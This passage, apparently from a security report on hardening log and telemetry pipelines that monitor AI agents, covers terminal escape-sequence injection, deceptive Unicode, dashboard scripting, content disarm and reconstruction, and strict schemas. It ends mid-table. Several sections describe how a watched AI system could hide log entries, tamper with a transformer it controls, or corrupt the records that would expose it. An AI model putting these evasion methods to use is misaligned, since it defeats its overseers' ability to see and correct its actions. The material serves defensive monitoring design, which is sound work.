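Many analysts read logs in a text terminal. A terminal displays most characters it receives, but after an escape character (ASCII 27), the terminal interprets the next few characters as a command. Ordinary programs use these escape sequences to colour a warning red or redraw a progress bar. In a hostile log record, they can move the cursor up and overwrite an earlier entry on the screen, or print text in the same colour as the background. The log file does not change, so a text search would still find the hidden entries. MITRE's *CWE-150* covers programs that pass such sequences on without neutralizing them.

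Moore (2003), in *Terminal Emulator Security Issues*, examined nine terminal programs. Two of them, Eterm and rxvt, had an escape sequence that saved the screen contents to a file, so a sender could write text of their choice to the analyst's disk. Several others could report their window title by placing it on the command line, as if the user had typed it. A sender could set the title to a command and then request the report, and the command would run if the user pressed Enter.

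Logs were a practical way to deliver these sequences. Moore found that nearly every network service passed text from outsiders to syslog without removing escape characters. Only some syslog programs removed them, and Apache cleaned its access log better than its error log. Konsole and SecureCRT, two terminals that supported fewer features, resisted both the file-writing and the title attacks.

Even then, Moore did not think the idea was new, since hackers had been sending hostile text to terminals for over ten years. Terminals have remained vulnerable. Gerzi began the research for *Don't Trust This Title* (2022) after text injected into a web application changed a terminal's colour. In 2023, David Leadbeater reported on dgl.cx ten terminal flaws that could let an attacker run code. The terminal WezTerm was vulnerable to Moore's title attack exactly as Moore had published it two decades earlier.

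Leadbeater also found variants of a 2008 flaw in several terminals, in which the terminal responded to an invalid request by repeating the sender's text. The flaw arose because other developers had followed an error in the documentation of xterm, an older terminal program. When Leadbeater tried the request on a real VT520, one of the physical terminals that these programs imitate, it did not send the text back.

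A diode does not stop attacks that use a terminal's replies, because the replies go to the analyst's command line and don't have to cross the link. An isolated log store does not stop them either, because the damage occurs on the computer running the terminal program, as Moore pointed out about the file-writing attack. That computer may be an ordinary office machine with internet access.

Such a machine can also give the sender feedback. Leadbeater found that one escape sequence made Apple's terminal look up an internet address in the displayed text. Anyone running the server for that address could learn that somebody had read the log, and the lookup could also carry data out of a system with no internet connection of its own.

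AI systems are now finding flaws of this kind. Nguyen (2026), in *"cat readme.txt" is not safe in iTerm2*, describes one that OpenAI's Codex discovered in iTerm2, a popular Mac terminal, where just displaying a text file could run an attacker's code. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41253* (2026), iTerm2 accepted messages meant for its remote login feature even when they came from displayed text. The attack also needed a malicious file with a certain kind of name in the folder the user was working in. A log record alone would not have been enough, but a monitor that saves captured files under their original names might have supplied that file.

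Several monitoring tools have recently had to fix the way they handle escape sequences:

- Splunk SOAR, which automates responses to security alerts, wrote web addresses to its logs without removing control characters. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-20260* notes that an attacker did not need to log in to exploit this.
- Inspektor Gadget, which observes programs running on Linux machines, could pass escape sequences to the operator's terminal. GCVE's *GHSA-34r5-6j7w-235f* (2026) adds that its JSON output was already safe.
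- GitHub's command-line tool displayed the logs of automated jobs without neutralizing escape sequences, a flaw that Corgea's *GitHub CLI* lists with a severity of 3.5 out of 10.

A low score is reasonable for most users, since a serious attack usually needs a vulnerable terminal or some further mistake by the reader. But it understates the danger to a monitor, because the attacker may only want to hide one line from an analyst.

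### Deceptive Unicode characters

Text can mislead a reader without any terminal commands. Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so Unicode includes invisible characters that control the direction of text. One of them, the right-to-left override, makes the characters after it appear in reverse order. If an agent creates a folder whose name is this character followed by "stroper", the screen shows "reports". An accurate log entry about that folder would look the same as the example record, even though the files came from a different folder.

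Leadbeater compares hidden escape sequences with Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson's *Trojan Source* (2021), which used the same trick to show code reviewers something different from what the computer would run.

Other characters have no width. If one of them sits inside "worker-07", the name looks normal, but a simple search for worker-07 will miss the entry. Replacing a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one that looks identical has the same effect. A language model that reads the log receives all the stored characters, including invisible ones, so it may respond to hidden text that a person checking its work on screen would not notice.

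### Scripts in web dashboards

If a dashboard inserts a log message into a web page unchanged, the browser treats anything in the message that looks like HTML as part of the page, including scripts, which are small programs that run in the browser. Security engineers call sending a script this way cross-site scripting. They call it blind cross-site scripting if the sender never sees the page where the script runs, as is the case for a sender behind a diode.

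The script runs with the analyst's login. It could remove entries from the page, mark alerts as resolved or read any records the analyst may read, all without an internet connection. If the browser has a connection, the script could also send the records out. Even without a script, a message could include a link to an image on the sender's server. The browser would request the image when it displayed the record, and the sender would learn that somebody had opened the record.

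### Encoding at display

The usual remedy is to encode the message just before displaying it, so that special characters appear but have no effect. For a web page, this means replacing < with `&lt;`, which browsers show as a bracket but do not interpret as markup. As a second barrier, the dashboard can give the browser a list of permitted scripts and image sources, and the browser will block all others.

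A terminal needs a different encoding. The Unix command `cat -v` shows the escape character as `^[`, so the analyst sees it and the terminal does not act on it. Leadbeater considers it safest to print only printable characters, and suggests encoding only the escape character as a compromise. This blocks most dangerous commands but still allows simpler deceptions, such as using backspaces to cover earlier text with later text. The viewer should also show invisible and direction-changing characters as visible codes, at least in fields where they have no ordinary use.

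Log records have to be encoded when they are displayed, because the developers of the program that stores them cannot know what will display them. According to the advisory reproduced by HOL Guard, Ember, a viewer for the Caddy web server's logs, did not do this. Caddy correctly wrote control characters as harmless JSON codes. Ember decoded them, as any JSON parser should, but then sent the original characters to the terminal without encoding them again. Anyone who could send the web server a request could therefore forge or hide rows on the operator's screen, or put text on the operator's clipboard.

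Owners can also choose a viewer that only draws characters and doesn't interpret any of them as commands. Programs such as screen and tmux, which run one terminal inside another, may not fully separate the outer terminal from the log text. Leadbeater warns that both have a command for passing text straight through to the outer terminal, although tmux has disabled it by default since version 3.3.

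### Cleaning on arrival or on display

Encoding at display fails if an analyst bypasses the proper viewer. *Weaponizing Plain Text* (STÖK, 2023) showed that escape sequences in a log take effect when somebody reads the file with commands such as cat or grep. Most command-line tools do not filter what they print, according to a 2024 discussion on the oss-sec mailing list. The discussion concerned libarchive, which was unusual in filtering its error messages. A contributor who was later linked to a backdoor in other software removed that filter, and libarchive's developers have since restored it. Cleaning records as they arrive would protect analysts whatever tool they used.

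Cleaning log entries on arrival can destroy evidence. The sample fix in MITRE's CWE-117 deletes every control character. In MITRE's example, an attacker enters "hacker", a line break and "Admin Access Granted" as the user name. After cleaning, the log contains "hackerAdmin Access Granted" on one line. The forgery fails, but an investigator can no longer tell that somebody attempted it. Deletion can also make two different names identical. On a one-way link, the monitor cannot request the original again.

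Discarding suspicious records would let an attacker keep an entry out of the log by adding one forbidden character. Apache's security model for its logging libraries requires them to accept any content from users, because a malicious value could otherwise cause a denial of service. A monitor can be stricter about the time, source and event fields, which have a limited range of valid values, as long as it keeps any record that fails these checks and raises an alarm.

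The best compromise is for the collector to encode the text reversibly on arrival and for the viewer to encode it again for the screen. If the collector stores the escape character as a visible code, and marks any identical code already in the message so the two can be told apart, people can safely grep the log in a terminal and an investigator can still recover the exact original. Without the second encoding, the viewer could repeat Ember's mistake.

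The control characters are then available as evidence. Some build tools use escape sequences to colour their output, so an alarm for every sequence would produce many false positives. Log messages have much less need for sequences that move the cursor, change the window title or write to the clipboard, so a monitor could flag any record that contains one.

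## Protocol breaks and content disarm and reconstruction

Encoding text for the screen protects the analyst, but not the driver, proxy, collector and database that have already handled the record. Owners can also change the data before most of that software reads it. A protocol break replaces the packets that carried a record, while content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) replaces the record itself.

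### What a protocol break removes

The two proxies around a diode perform a protocol break between them. For the example record from worker-07, the steps might be:

1. The sending proxy accepts the TCP connection from the logging program and receives its packets, which go no further.
2. The proxy discards the headers, with their addresses, port numbers and options.
3. It joins the contents of the packets in order, which gives the payload (the data that the packets carried), 123 bytes of JSON.
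4. It writes the payload into a frame of fixed size. A 1,024-byte frame could hold a two-byte length, the 123 bytes and 899 zeros.
5. On the other side of the diode, the receiving proxy checks that the length is no more than 1,022, takes out the payload and opens a new connection to the collector, with headers of its own.

The headers that reach the collector therefore contain nothing that the watched system wrote. This is valuable because network stacks, the code that reads headers, have had serious flaws. In June 2020 the security firm JSOF disclosed 19 of them, named Ripple20, in a stack sold by Treck. One of the worst could let a sender run code on a device by sending packets with inconsistent lengths. That December another firm, Forescout, disclosed 33 flaws, named Amnesia:33, in four open-source stacks. One stack used a number in the TCP header to find where the ordinary data began,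 without checking that this position was inside the packet. Most of the affected products were small devices such as printers and industrial controllers, but the operating systems of larger computers have had similar flaws.

A proxy that writes new headers stops these attacks from reaching the collector. But the proxy has its own network stack, and an attacker who takes over the proxy can send anything across the fibre. Story and den Besten's diode carries data as UDP, so the receiving computer's operating system still has to parse headers, and a hijacked sending proxy could send malformed ones.

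The protocol break is stronger if a fixed circuit on the receiving side checks the frames before any software reads them. Everfox, which makes such equipment, describes a device that works this way in its brochure *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024). Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* uses the term "protocol filtering diode" for hardware that carries data one way and removes and reconstructs the headers.

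A protocol break leaves the payload unchanged. It delivers any terminal escape sequence in a message, any dots and slashes in a tag, and any malformed headers in recorded network traffic.

### How CDR works

Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) never passes on the original file. In Everfox's example, the software extracts information that describes a PDF document, discards the file, and builds a new PDF from the description. A malware scanner, by contrast, passes on the original file if it finds no signs of an attack. CDR doesn't have to recognize an attack to remove it, so it can stop one that nobody has seen before.

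CDR has three stages, which a screenshot in a compressed image format can illustrate. First, software transforms the file into something much simpler, in this case a width, a height and a grid of pixels. Next, a checker verifies the simple version. If each pixel takes three bytes, a screen 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high must take exactly

$$1{,}920 \times 1{,}080 \times 3 = 6{,}220{,}800$$

bytes. Any bytes at all make a valid picture, so the checker has only to compare the lengths. Finally, different software builds a new image file from the pixels. The rebuilt file has no comments or leftover data from the original, and its internal lengths are correct because trusted code wrote them.

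A polyglot is a file that is valid in two formats at once, such as an image that is also a program. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) describes ImSan, a small content disarm and reconstruction tool for images. ImSan writes a new image without the material hidden before or after the original or in its comments, and it handles 21 formats.

Files inside other files need the same treatment. Everfox's equipment unpacks them layer by layer and removes anything it cannot transform. It also ignores a file's name and identifies its type by whether a parser for that type succeeds. This would have mattered with FORCEDENTRY, an exploit delivered in a PDF with a misleading name.

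Some products rebuild less of a file than others. SecureIQLab's *2024 Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR) Validation Report* describes CDR mainly as removing risky elements, such as macros (small programs inside documents) and embedded objects, before reconstructing the file. A product that did only this might leave FORCEDENTRY's malformed image in place, because the image was an ordinary type of content that contained malicious values. Buyers should ask whether a product decodes and rewrites every part of a file or copies some parts unchanged.

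### CDR for logs, traces and attached files

A log record is easier to rebuild than a PDF. Suppose a hostile record contains the source field twice, first with the value worker-07 and then with worker-12. Some JSON parsers keep the first value and others keep the last, so a filter and a database could attribute the record to different machines. A transformer that rejects duplicates, or always keeps the first value, writes a new record with one source, so every later program reads the same value. Rebuilding also removes unexpected fields and excessive nesting.

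CDR has to preserve the message text because the analyst wants to read it. It can encode escape characters in the text, but false statements and instructions aimed at a language model pass through unchanged.

A trace is a tree of timed steps, most of which name a parent step. A transformer could flatten the tree into a table with one fixed-size row per step. A simple checker could then confirm that every row has the right width and that no step ends before it starts. Checking that every parent exists is harder, because the checker has to store earlier rows.

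For attached files, owners have to decide what they can do without. Turning each page of a PDF into a picture is thorough, but the text is no longer searchable. Some content can't go through CDR at all. If an analyst wants to study a malicious program or a malformed packet, it has to go to an isolated environment in its original form, because disarming it would destroy what the analyst needs to examine.

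Companies already send logs through this kind of equipment. Everfox's device can send syslog messages from its less trusted server to the more trusted side, processing them the same way as other data. Nexor's *The silent workhorse of cross domain assurance* lists exporting security logs from classified networks as a use of the company's diode, which also performs a protocol break and validates content.

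### What the tests measured

Independent laboratories have tested CDR, but the published results mostly concern one product, OPSWAT's Deep CDR. SecureIQLab gave it 100% in every category, covering Office documents, PDFs, images, polyglots and deeply nested files, but did not publish the number of samples. Only five categories included a test of whether harmless files remained usable. SE Labs' *Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR)* (2023) reports a test with threats hidden in office documents, web pages and archives. OPSWAT (2026) says that Deep CDR got a perfect accuracy score in that test, and that a third laboratory, AV-Comparatives, recorded 100% on more than 300 cases in about 50 file formats in September 2026.

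These results are good evidence that the product removes common attacks from common files, but weaker evidence of how it would perform against a determined attacker. If 1% of attacks could get through, 300 randomly chosen attacks would still all fail about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. An attacker also doesn't choose attacks at random, and can keep testing privately until one works.

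The laboratories tested whether the rebuilt file could still do harm. None of the published descriptions mentions an attempt to take over the CDR software, or a test on log records. Academic work doesn't fill the gap. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* leaves testing commercial CDR tools, and ways to bypass them, to future research. *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of RTF Files a Zero File Trust Methodology* notes a lack of detailed discussion of CDR's effectiveness and drawbacks, then measures its own system, also named DeepCDR.

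### The transformer is also a parser

CDR has to read a hostile file before it can discard it. The transformer needs a parser for every format it accepts, which can mean hundreds of parsers. Bratus, in *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, warns that errors in software that receives and validates data create vulnerabilities, and CDR software does both. A monitor that used to accept only four short fields could become less safe if its owners added CDR so that it could accept PDFs.

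FORCEDENTRY shows that this is a practical danger. Beer and Groß found that iMessage opened the hostile file, which it treated as an animated GIF, to make a copy that would loop forever. Apple's code was thus doing something very close to CDR, and the attack took control while that code was reading the original.

The usual response is to run the transformer where its failure can do little harm. Everfox puts the software that reads complex files on one machine, the checking circuit on another and the software that builds new files on a third. An attacker who takes over the first machine still has to get past the circuit, which accepts only simple, well-formed structures.

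A cheaper option is a disposable machine, a virtual computer that opens one file and is then deleted. The attacker needs another flaw to escape the machine before it is deleted. It's hard to know how much protection that adds. NCSC has said that its own judgements of how hard flaws are to find and exploit are more an art than a science.

Everfox's equipment can start a new process for each item, so that one item cannot affect the next. This suits files better than logs, because logs can arrive too quickly. If starting a process takes a millisecond, 50,000 records a second would keep 50 processors busy just starting processes. Everfox also allows the process to be reset after a set period, but then a hostile record can tamper with every later record that the same process handles. Using a separate process for each source would limit the tampering to the attacker's own records.

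### How a grammar becomes a circuit

In a hardware check, fixed circuit logic examines the data's structure before software does. Engineers usually build the circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip they can configure for a particular job after manufacture. Unlike an ordinary processor, the circuit has no stored instructions for hostile data to replace. It can still contain mistakes, but a mistake in its rules normally just makes it accept or reject the wrong message.

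Dahlstrom, Guzman and colleagues, in *Automatic Construction of Hardware Traffic Validators*, built a tool chain that turns a grammar into such a circuit. One of their examples accepts an "a", then one or more "b"s, then a "c":

```
G  : 'a' Bs 'c'
Bs : 'b' | Bs 'b'
```

The vertical bar means "or", so Bs is either a single "b" or a shorter run of "b"s followed by one more. A standard program, Bison, converts the rules into tables that specify what to do in each situation. There are two main actions. A shift saves the next symbol on a stack, and a reduction replaces symbols on the stack with the name of the rule they match. For the input "abbc", the circuit does this:

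| Symbol read | Action | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| a | Shift | a |
| b | Shift, then reduce "b" to Bs | a Bs |
| b | Shift, then reduce "Bs b" to Bs | a Bs |
| c | Shift, then reduce "a Bs c" to G | G |
| End of input | Accept | |

If the input were "abx", the tables would have no entry for "x" at that point, and the circuit would drop the message. The stack lets the same method handle nested formats such as JSON, where every opening bracket needs a matching closing one.

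Only the tables change from one grammar to another. Dahlstrom and colleagues combine them with a general-purpose parser written in C, test it on sample messages, and then use a commercial tool to convert the C code into a circuit. They run the same samples through a simulation of the circuit to check that it behaves like the software. These tests can reveal mistakes but can't rule them out, and an error in the grammar or the C code would end up in the hardware.

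The first tables were too big to be practical, largely because many entries were empty or repeated. For JSON with Unicode text, removing these cut the tables from 406,944 bytes to 30,320. The finished parser used 2% of the memory blocks on a mid-sized chip and less than 1% of its other main resources.

The circuit was slow, though. In simulation, it needed about 50 clock cycles per byte at 125 million cycles a second, so it processed roughly 2.5 megabytes a second, or 2% of a gigabit link. The example record would take about 49 microseconds, so one circuit could check about 20,000 such records a second. Checking 50,000 a second would require three circuits in parallel, which looks feasible because each is small. A circuit for a fixed frame, which needs no stack, should be much faster.

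The grammar also limits what the circuit can check. Its rules handle brackets and quotation marks well, but they handle fields that begin with their own length poorly, because they need a separate case for every possible length. A transformer can avoid this by writing fixed-size fields. The circuit's stack is fixed at 2 kilobytes in this design, so the circuit must reject anything nested too deeply to fit.

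Owners should also find out how the circuit can be changed. Changing the first version of Everfox's checker required physical access, while the second has a management interface protected by cryptography. Dahlstrom and colleagues present the ability to update their device over any of its connections as an advantage. A monitor would be safer if the connection from the watched system could not carry updates.

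### Who controls the transformer

Most CDR equipment is designed to stop an outsider who sends a hostile file to a machine that the defenders own. The transformer may be on the less trusted network, but it starts out uncompromised. A monitored system may instead control the machine that the transformer runs on, so it could tamper with the transformer without exploiting a vulnerability.

Let $T(x)$ be what an honest transformer produces from the input $x$, and let $L$ be the set of all messages that the checking circuit accepts. The monitor receives only messages of the form $T(x)$ while the transformer is honest, but a transformer controlled by the watched system can get any message in $L$ through to the monitor. For example, an honest transformer might encode every escape character, but if the circuit also accepts unencoded ones, a dishonest transformer can send them.

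The monitor's software must therefore handle everything in $L$ safely, and the owners can rely only on rules that the circuit enforces. They can make $L$ smaller with a strict schema, which states exactly which fields and values a message may contain.

Alternatively, the owners can run the transformer on their own machine between the two systems. One diode would carry raw telemetry from the watched system to this machine, and a second, with the checking circuit, would carry the results to the monitor. Both diodes point the same way, so this is not the two-way arrangement that NCSC and its partners warn against. The watched system can still attack the transformer, but it gets no feedback on whether the attack worked, and the owners can wipe the machine every night without the watched system's permission.

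Even then, a hijacked transformer can read every record in full, and can delete one or replace it with a false but well-formed record that the circuit will accept. If the operating system's file records and an AI agent's own log go through the same transformer, the agent may be able to corrupt the records that would have exposed it. Using a separate transformer for each log prevents this.

A digital signature can't verify a file after CDR, because the signature covers the exact bytes of the original and CDR changes them. Everfox's products can check the signatures on outgoing emails and then remove them, but the recipient has to trust the machine that checked them.

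### From NCSC's import pattern to a pipeline

CDR's three stages draw heavily on NCSC's *Pattern for Safely Importing Data*, which Glasswall credits with introducing "transform and verify". The pattern covered only how to import data from an untrusted source into a protected network without letting in malware.

NCSC later published 13 principles for cross domain solutions, each describing a protection against a type of attack. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* reports that they came out of pilots with public and private organizations and tests by commercial laboratories. In Everfox's list, the principle on content attacks kept the earlier approach. Under it, designers should turn complex data into simple types and check their structure in hardware, but they can use software to check whether the data is valid for the application. Other principles covered topics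 such as management, auditing and recovery after a compromise.

In May 2026 NCSC changed its approach again. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) starts from the data flows an organization needs and assumes that attackers can use unknown flaws and chain several attacks together. It rejects the idea of cross domain as "just a single appliance" between two networks, meant to eliminate risk. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the architecture as a pipeline, a sequence of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones of trust.

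Six new design principles replace the earlier 13 for new architectures, according to *Cyber security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The 13 will remain in NCSC's assurance scheme for some time, but the import and export patterns are being phased out. NCSC has promised new patterns, and in October it was still discussing with industry what techUK's *Cross domain* (2026) called its "evolving approach".

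The change makes sense for monitors. Transforming and verifying are still useful, but a buyer of an import device could easily think the job ended at the network boundary. Some of the danger in a log record comes much later, when a terminal or browser displays it. A pipeline can include encoding at that point. It can also include keeping a copy of what arrived, a step the import pattern's name hardly suggests.

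### Keeping the originals

When CDR removes an exploit, it also destroys the evidence of the attack. Suppose a watched system hides an exploit in an image, and the transformer turns the image into pixels and discards the file. The monitor is safe, but nobody learns that the watched system attacked it. In AI oversight, that attempt might be the most important thing the monitor could have recorded.

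The equipment may not raise an alarm either. Everfox says its software deliberately doesn't look for malicious content, though it logs files it can't extract or rebuild as expected, which may point to an attack. An exploit in a part of the file that the transformer ignores would leave no such log entry.

When manually imported data fails a security check, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence agency, requires organizations to quarantine it until someone has reviewed it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advises organizations to log every transfer, ideally with who authorized it, what moved, and when, why and how. Neither measure preserves the original of a file that CDR rebuilt successfully.

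A monitor's owners could keep all the original telemetry in a separate store. A splitter in the fibre, like the one in Story and den Besten's diode, could send one copy to the transformer and another to the store. The store would save the incoming bytes in fixed-size blocks without interpreting them, so it would need almost no parser. Because the copy is made before the transformer, a hijacked transformer couldn't alter the stored copy. Owners would have to keep search tools and virus scanners away from the store, since these open and parse files automatically.

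The monitor could keep a digest of each original beside the rebuilt record to link the two versions. An investigator who doubted a record could then find the original and open it on a disposable machine with no connection to the monitor. Storing the originals would take about half a terabyte a day at 50,000 example records a second, so owners might keep ordinary originals for a few weeks and suspicious ones indefinitely.

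Comparing the originals with the transformer's output can also help detect attacks. An ordinary logging library serializes records consistently, so a transformer that follows the same conventions should usually produce exactly the bytes it received. If it doesn't, something in the original was unusual, perhaps a duplicate field or a strange encoding. Most differences will probably be harmless bugs or software updates, but the comparison takes little compute and would flag the record with two sources. It works less well for images and PDFs, because CDR nearly always changes them.

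## Strict schemas and the cost of rich telemetry

A strict schema is an exact statement of the fields, types, lengths and values that a message may contain. For the example record from worker-07, it might look like this:

| Field | Accepted values |
|---|---|
| time | 20 characters in the pattern of 2026-11-03T14:07:22Z, within a day of the monitor's own clock |
| source | One of 40 machine names on a list |
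| event | One of 12 event types |
| message | Up to 200 printable ASCII characters, without quotation marks or backslashes |

Each field must appear once, in this order, with nothing extra. This schema would stop several of the attacks in earlier sections, even if whoever writes it has never heard of them. It rejects a source name that is too long, or that contains dots and slashes, because that name is not on the list. It rejects a terminal's escape character because that character is not printable.

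NCSC calls this a "known good" model and advises industrial operators to apply schemas where data crosses between networks and in front of important services. The opposite approach, often called sanitization, is to search for known signs of attack and alter them. In lessons from SafeDocs, a programme on safer data formats at the US defence research agency DARPA, Bratus advises against sanitization in high-assurance systems because attackers can bypass the filter or even make use of it. Internet Explorer 8, for example, had a filter that rewrote suspicious parts of web pages to block hostile scripts. *Curing the Vulnerable Parser* (Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues, 2017) reports that this filter turned some harmless pages into vulnerable ones.

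A field can satisfy its schema and still carry hidden data. Base64 encodes any bytes as letters, digits and a few symbols, so a field of 200 such characters can hold 150 bytes, including a compressed file. NCSC suggests decoding the field and checking what is inside. But decoding adds code that hostile data can reach, so the monitor is safer leaving the field as text unless a later program will decode it anyway.

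Strict schemas are harder to maintain on a one-way link because an honest sender gets no error message when the monitor rejects its records. If developers add a new event type before updating the monitor's schema, the monitor will reject every record that uses it. The owners have to update the schema first, track the number of rejections, and keep the rejected records unparsed in the store of originals.

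### Checking the whole record before acting

Suppose a collector reads the fields in order and creates a file for each new source as soon as it has read the name. It then finds that the message is too long and rejects the record, but the file already exists. The sender has made the collector act on an invalid record.

Language-theoretic security has a rule against this, "Full Recognition Before Processing" (*LANGSEC explained in a few slogans*). A dedicated part of the program, the recognizer, checks the complete record and, if every check passes, builds the structure that the rest of the program will use. No other code touches the raw bytes. The opposite is a shotgun parser, which scatters its checks through the processing code, so that at most points nobody can tell what the program has already checked.

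In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues reviewed the 47 flaws reported between January 2015 and June 2016 in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, to estimate how many the rule and related ones would have prevented. They judged that better input handling would have averted 35, so most of the flaws seem to have had little to do with cryptography. They attributed 13 to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing input that the program should have rejected. These are judgements in hindsight by people who favour the approach, and nobody rebuilt OpenSSL to test them.

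The rule conflicts with Jon Postel's old internet advice to "be liberal in what you accept from others". In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argue that this advice helped different programs work together but made them less secure, because programs that tolerate errors do so in different ways. A monitor's owners may still have to accept records from a sender with a harmless bug. In that case, Momot and colleagues would have them write the exception into the specification, so that it matches what the monitor accepts.

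### A ladder of formats

Language-theoretic security also offers a reason to prefer some formats to others. It treats a format as a language, meaning the set of all byte sequences that count as valid, and a parser as a machine that decides whether a sequence belongs to the set. In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky arranged languages in a hierarchy, in which each level up needs a more powerful machine:

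| Level | What the parser needs | Telemetry example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed number of states | A fixed-length record |
| Context-free | A stack as well | JSON with lists inside lists |
| Context-sensitive | Enough memory to compare distant parts of the input | A trace whose steps refer to other steps |
| Unrestricted | A general-purpose computer | A Python pickle, which can run code |

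A parser only needs to track its position to check a fixed-length record. It never has to re-examine an earlier part of the record to decide what comes next, so code that reads one record safely should remain safe when it reads a million.

Programmers often try to check nested JSON with regular expressions, which in their original form have no stack and so can't track nesting of arbitrary depth. They can write a pattern that handles ten levels of nesting, but an attacker can send eleven. Sassaman and colleagues consider JSON close to ideal for data that has to nest, and advise against anything more complex. Momot and colleagues are more precise and recommend staying within the deterministic context-free languages, for which a parser never has to guess which rule applies.

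Checking that every parent step in a trace exists requires remembering earlier steps, and programmers are more likely to forget this kind of check than a check on a single field. Momot and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that an item's validity can depend on what contains it but should not depend on something elsewhere in the document. A trace that nested each step inside its parent would follow this rule. But a step usually finishes before its parent does, so the sender would have to hold the whole trace until it was complete, and a monitor may need to see the steps sooner.

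Pickle, a Python format that AI researchers use heavily, is open to unsafe deserialization. No program can decide for every pickle whether it is harmless. Suppose a checker were always right. An attacker could write a pickle that ran the checker on itself, then did harm if the result was "harmless" and nothing if the result was "harmful". Either result would be wrong. A real checker therefore has to let some harmful pickles through, reject some harmless ones, or sometimes fail to return a result.

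In 2016 this problem lost a lot of money for investors in the DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. The fund accepted contracts in the form of programs. *Curing the Vulnerable Parser* points out that the program that drained the fund was valid and passed every check. Ethereum charged a fee for each operation, but the fee did not limit what a program could do. A monitor that ran code from its telemetry under a time limit would have the same weakness.

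Simpler formats also make it easier to prevent disagreements between parsers, like the one over the record with two sources. Sassaman and colleagues describe certificates, which prove a website's identity, that contained several names. OpenSSL returned only the first name, while Firefox could accept the same certificate for any site. For deterministic context-free languages, a procedure can always determine whether two grammars accept the same messages, though Momot and colleagues admit that it is hardly practical for developers. No such procedure can exist for context-free languages in general.

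### How far the ladder can be trusted

The ladder of language classes is more useful for designing a format than for predicting how many flaws its parsers will have. Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith note in *Seventy Years of Parsing* that most practical formats have a maximum size and are therefore finite, which puts them below the regular languages. In theory, a parser could look up each message in a list of valid ones, but the list would have more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

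Length fields don't fit the classic hierarchy well either, even though a parser only has to read a number and count. Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's *Formal Language Classes* describes calc-regular languages, a new class that the university's researchers proposed for such formats after a wrong length caused the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL. A simple format doesn't help if a programmer forgets to check a size, and a long name was enough to trigger Fluent Bit's container-name overflow.

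Counts of published flaws somewhat support the case for simplicity. In 2017 *Curing the Vulnerable Parser* counted 850 related to XML and 96 related to JSON. Of the XML flaws, 216 involved a feature, absent from JSON, that makes the parser fetch outside documents while reading. But XML is older, and the comparison doesn't adjust for how much people used each format or how hard they looked for flaws.

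A strict schema can also put a format in a simpler language class. Parsing general JSON requires a stack, but the schema at the start of this section forbids nesting, so a regular expression can check the structure of the whole record. The monitor benefits only if this check runs before any general JSON parser.

### What SafeDocs recommends

Bratus states the main SafeDocs recommendation as a requirement that developers model a format down to the individual bits, in machine-readable form. They should then generate the parser from the model instead of writing it by hand.

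The model has to include relationships between fields. Specifications often list field sizes and types in tables but explain in English how the fields depend on each other. Programmers may generate code from the tables and leave the remaining checks until later, when the program is already acting on the data. Bratus also insists that metadata, such as lengths, type codes and labels, needs the same checks as everything else, because some code will eventually use it, if only to display it. Even a sender's credentials have to be parsed before the program can establish who the sender is.

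SafeDocs produced several tools for this. Hammer lets programmers write a parser in C or another common language, in a style that follows the grammar line by line. DaeDaLus generates memory-safe parsers from a description of the format, and some of the other tools support mathematical proofs.

ASN.1, an older attempt at the same idea, is a standard notation for describing messages, with tools that generate code from the descriptions. *Curing the Vulnerable Parser* found 95 published flaws related to ASN.1 and concluded that its complicated encoding rules and tools had cancelled out the expected gain. Generating a parser moves the risk into the generator, which is worthwhile if the generator is simpler and better tested than the many handwritten parsers it replaces.

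### The hardened DNP3 parser

The best practical test of these ideas involved DNP3, a protocol that carries readings and commands across much of the US power grid. Adam Crain and Chris Sistrunk tested more than 20 DNP3 products by fuzzing, or sending them large numbers of malformed messages to see whether they failed. Only two had no detectable faults, according to Bratus, Crain and colleagues in *Implementing a vertically hardened DNP3 control stack for power applications*. The work led to 31 public security advisories.

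Bratus, Crain and colleagues list 19 flaws, 11 of them in masters, the computers that supervise equipment in substations. A master is in much the same position as a monitor because it has to read whatever the equipment sends. Eight of the 19 flaws made a program loop forever or for a very long time, usually because a message specified data that it did not contain.

Bratus, Crain and colleagues blame the DNP3 standard as well as the programmers. The standard's diagrams make the protocol look simple, but essential rules appear only in the surrounding text. One rule implies that a packet must contain at least one byte of the message it carries. Some programmers missed this, and their products failed when sent an empty packet with correct headers.

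The team collected all such rules into a grammar and used Hammer to build a parser from it. This work exposed questions the standard had left open. For example, a DNP3 reading can give its time as an offset from a base time earlier in the message. The standard seems to require the base time, but many products accept a reading without one and use a default. The new parser does too, because otherwise it would not work with existing equipment.

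The team put the parser in a proxy that checks messages between substations and masters. The parser covered 70–80% of the standard. Crain and Sistrunk's fuzzer found only one bug, which let a sender exhaust the proxy's resources, and the team fixed it. A general-purpose fuzzer caused no crashes in about 16 hours.

This is a good result for new code, especially as the commercial products had already been in use for some time. But the team was testing its own work, partly with a tool that one member had helped write, and 16 hours without a crash does not rule one out. Bratus himself warns against relying on fuzzing alone.

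The fault-free commercial products also supported only small, conservative parts of DNP3. A monitor's owners may learn more from this than from the new parser. A power company has to support the protocol its equipment uses, whereas the owners of a new monitor can often choose a smaller format from the start.

### One event in three formats

The smallest useful format might be a fixed record of 15 bytes. The file-reading event from worker-07 would look like this:

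| Bytes | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Time, in nanoseconds since the start of 1970 | 1,793,714,842,000,000,000 |
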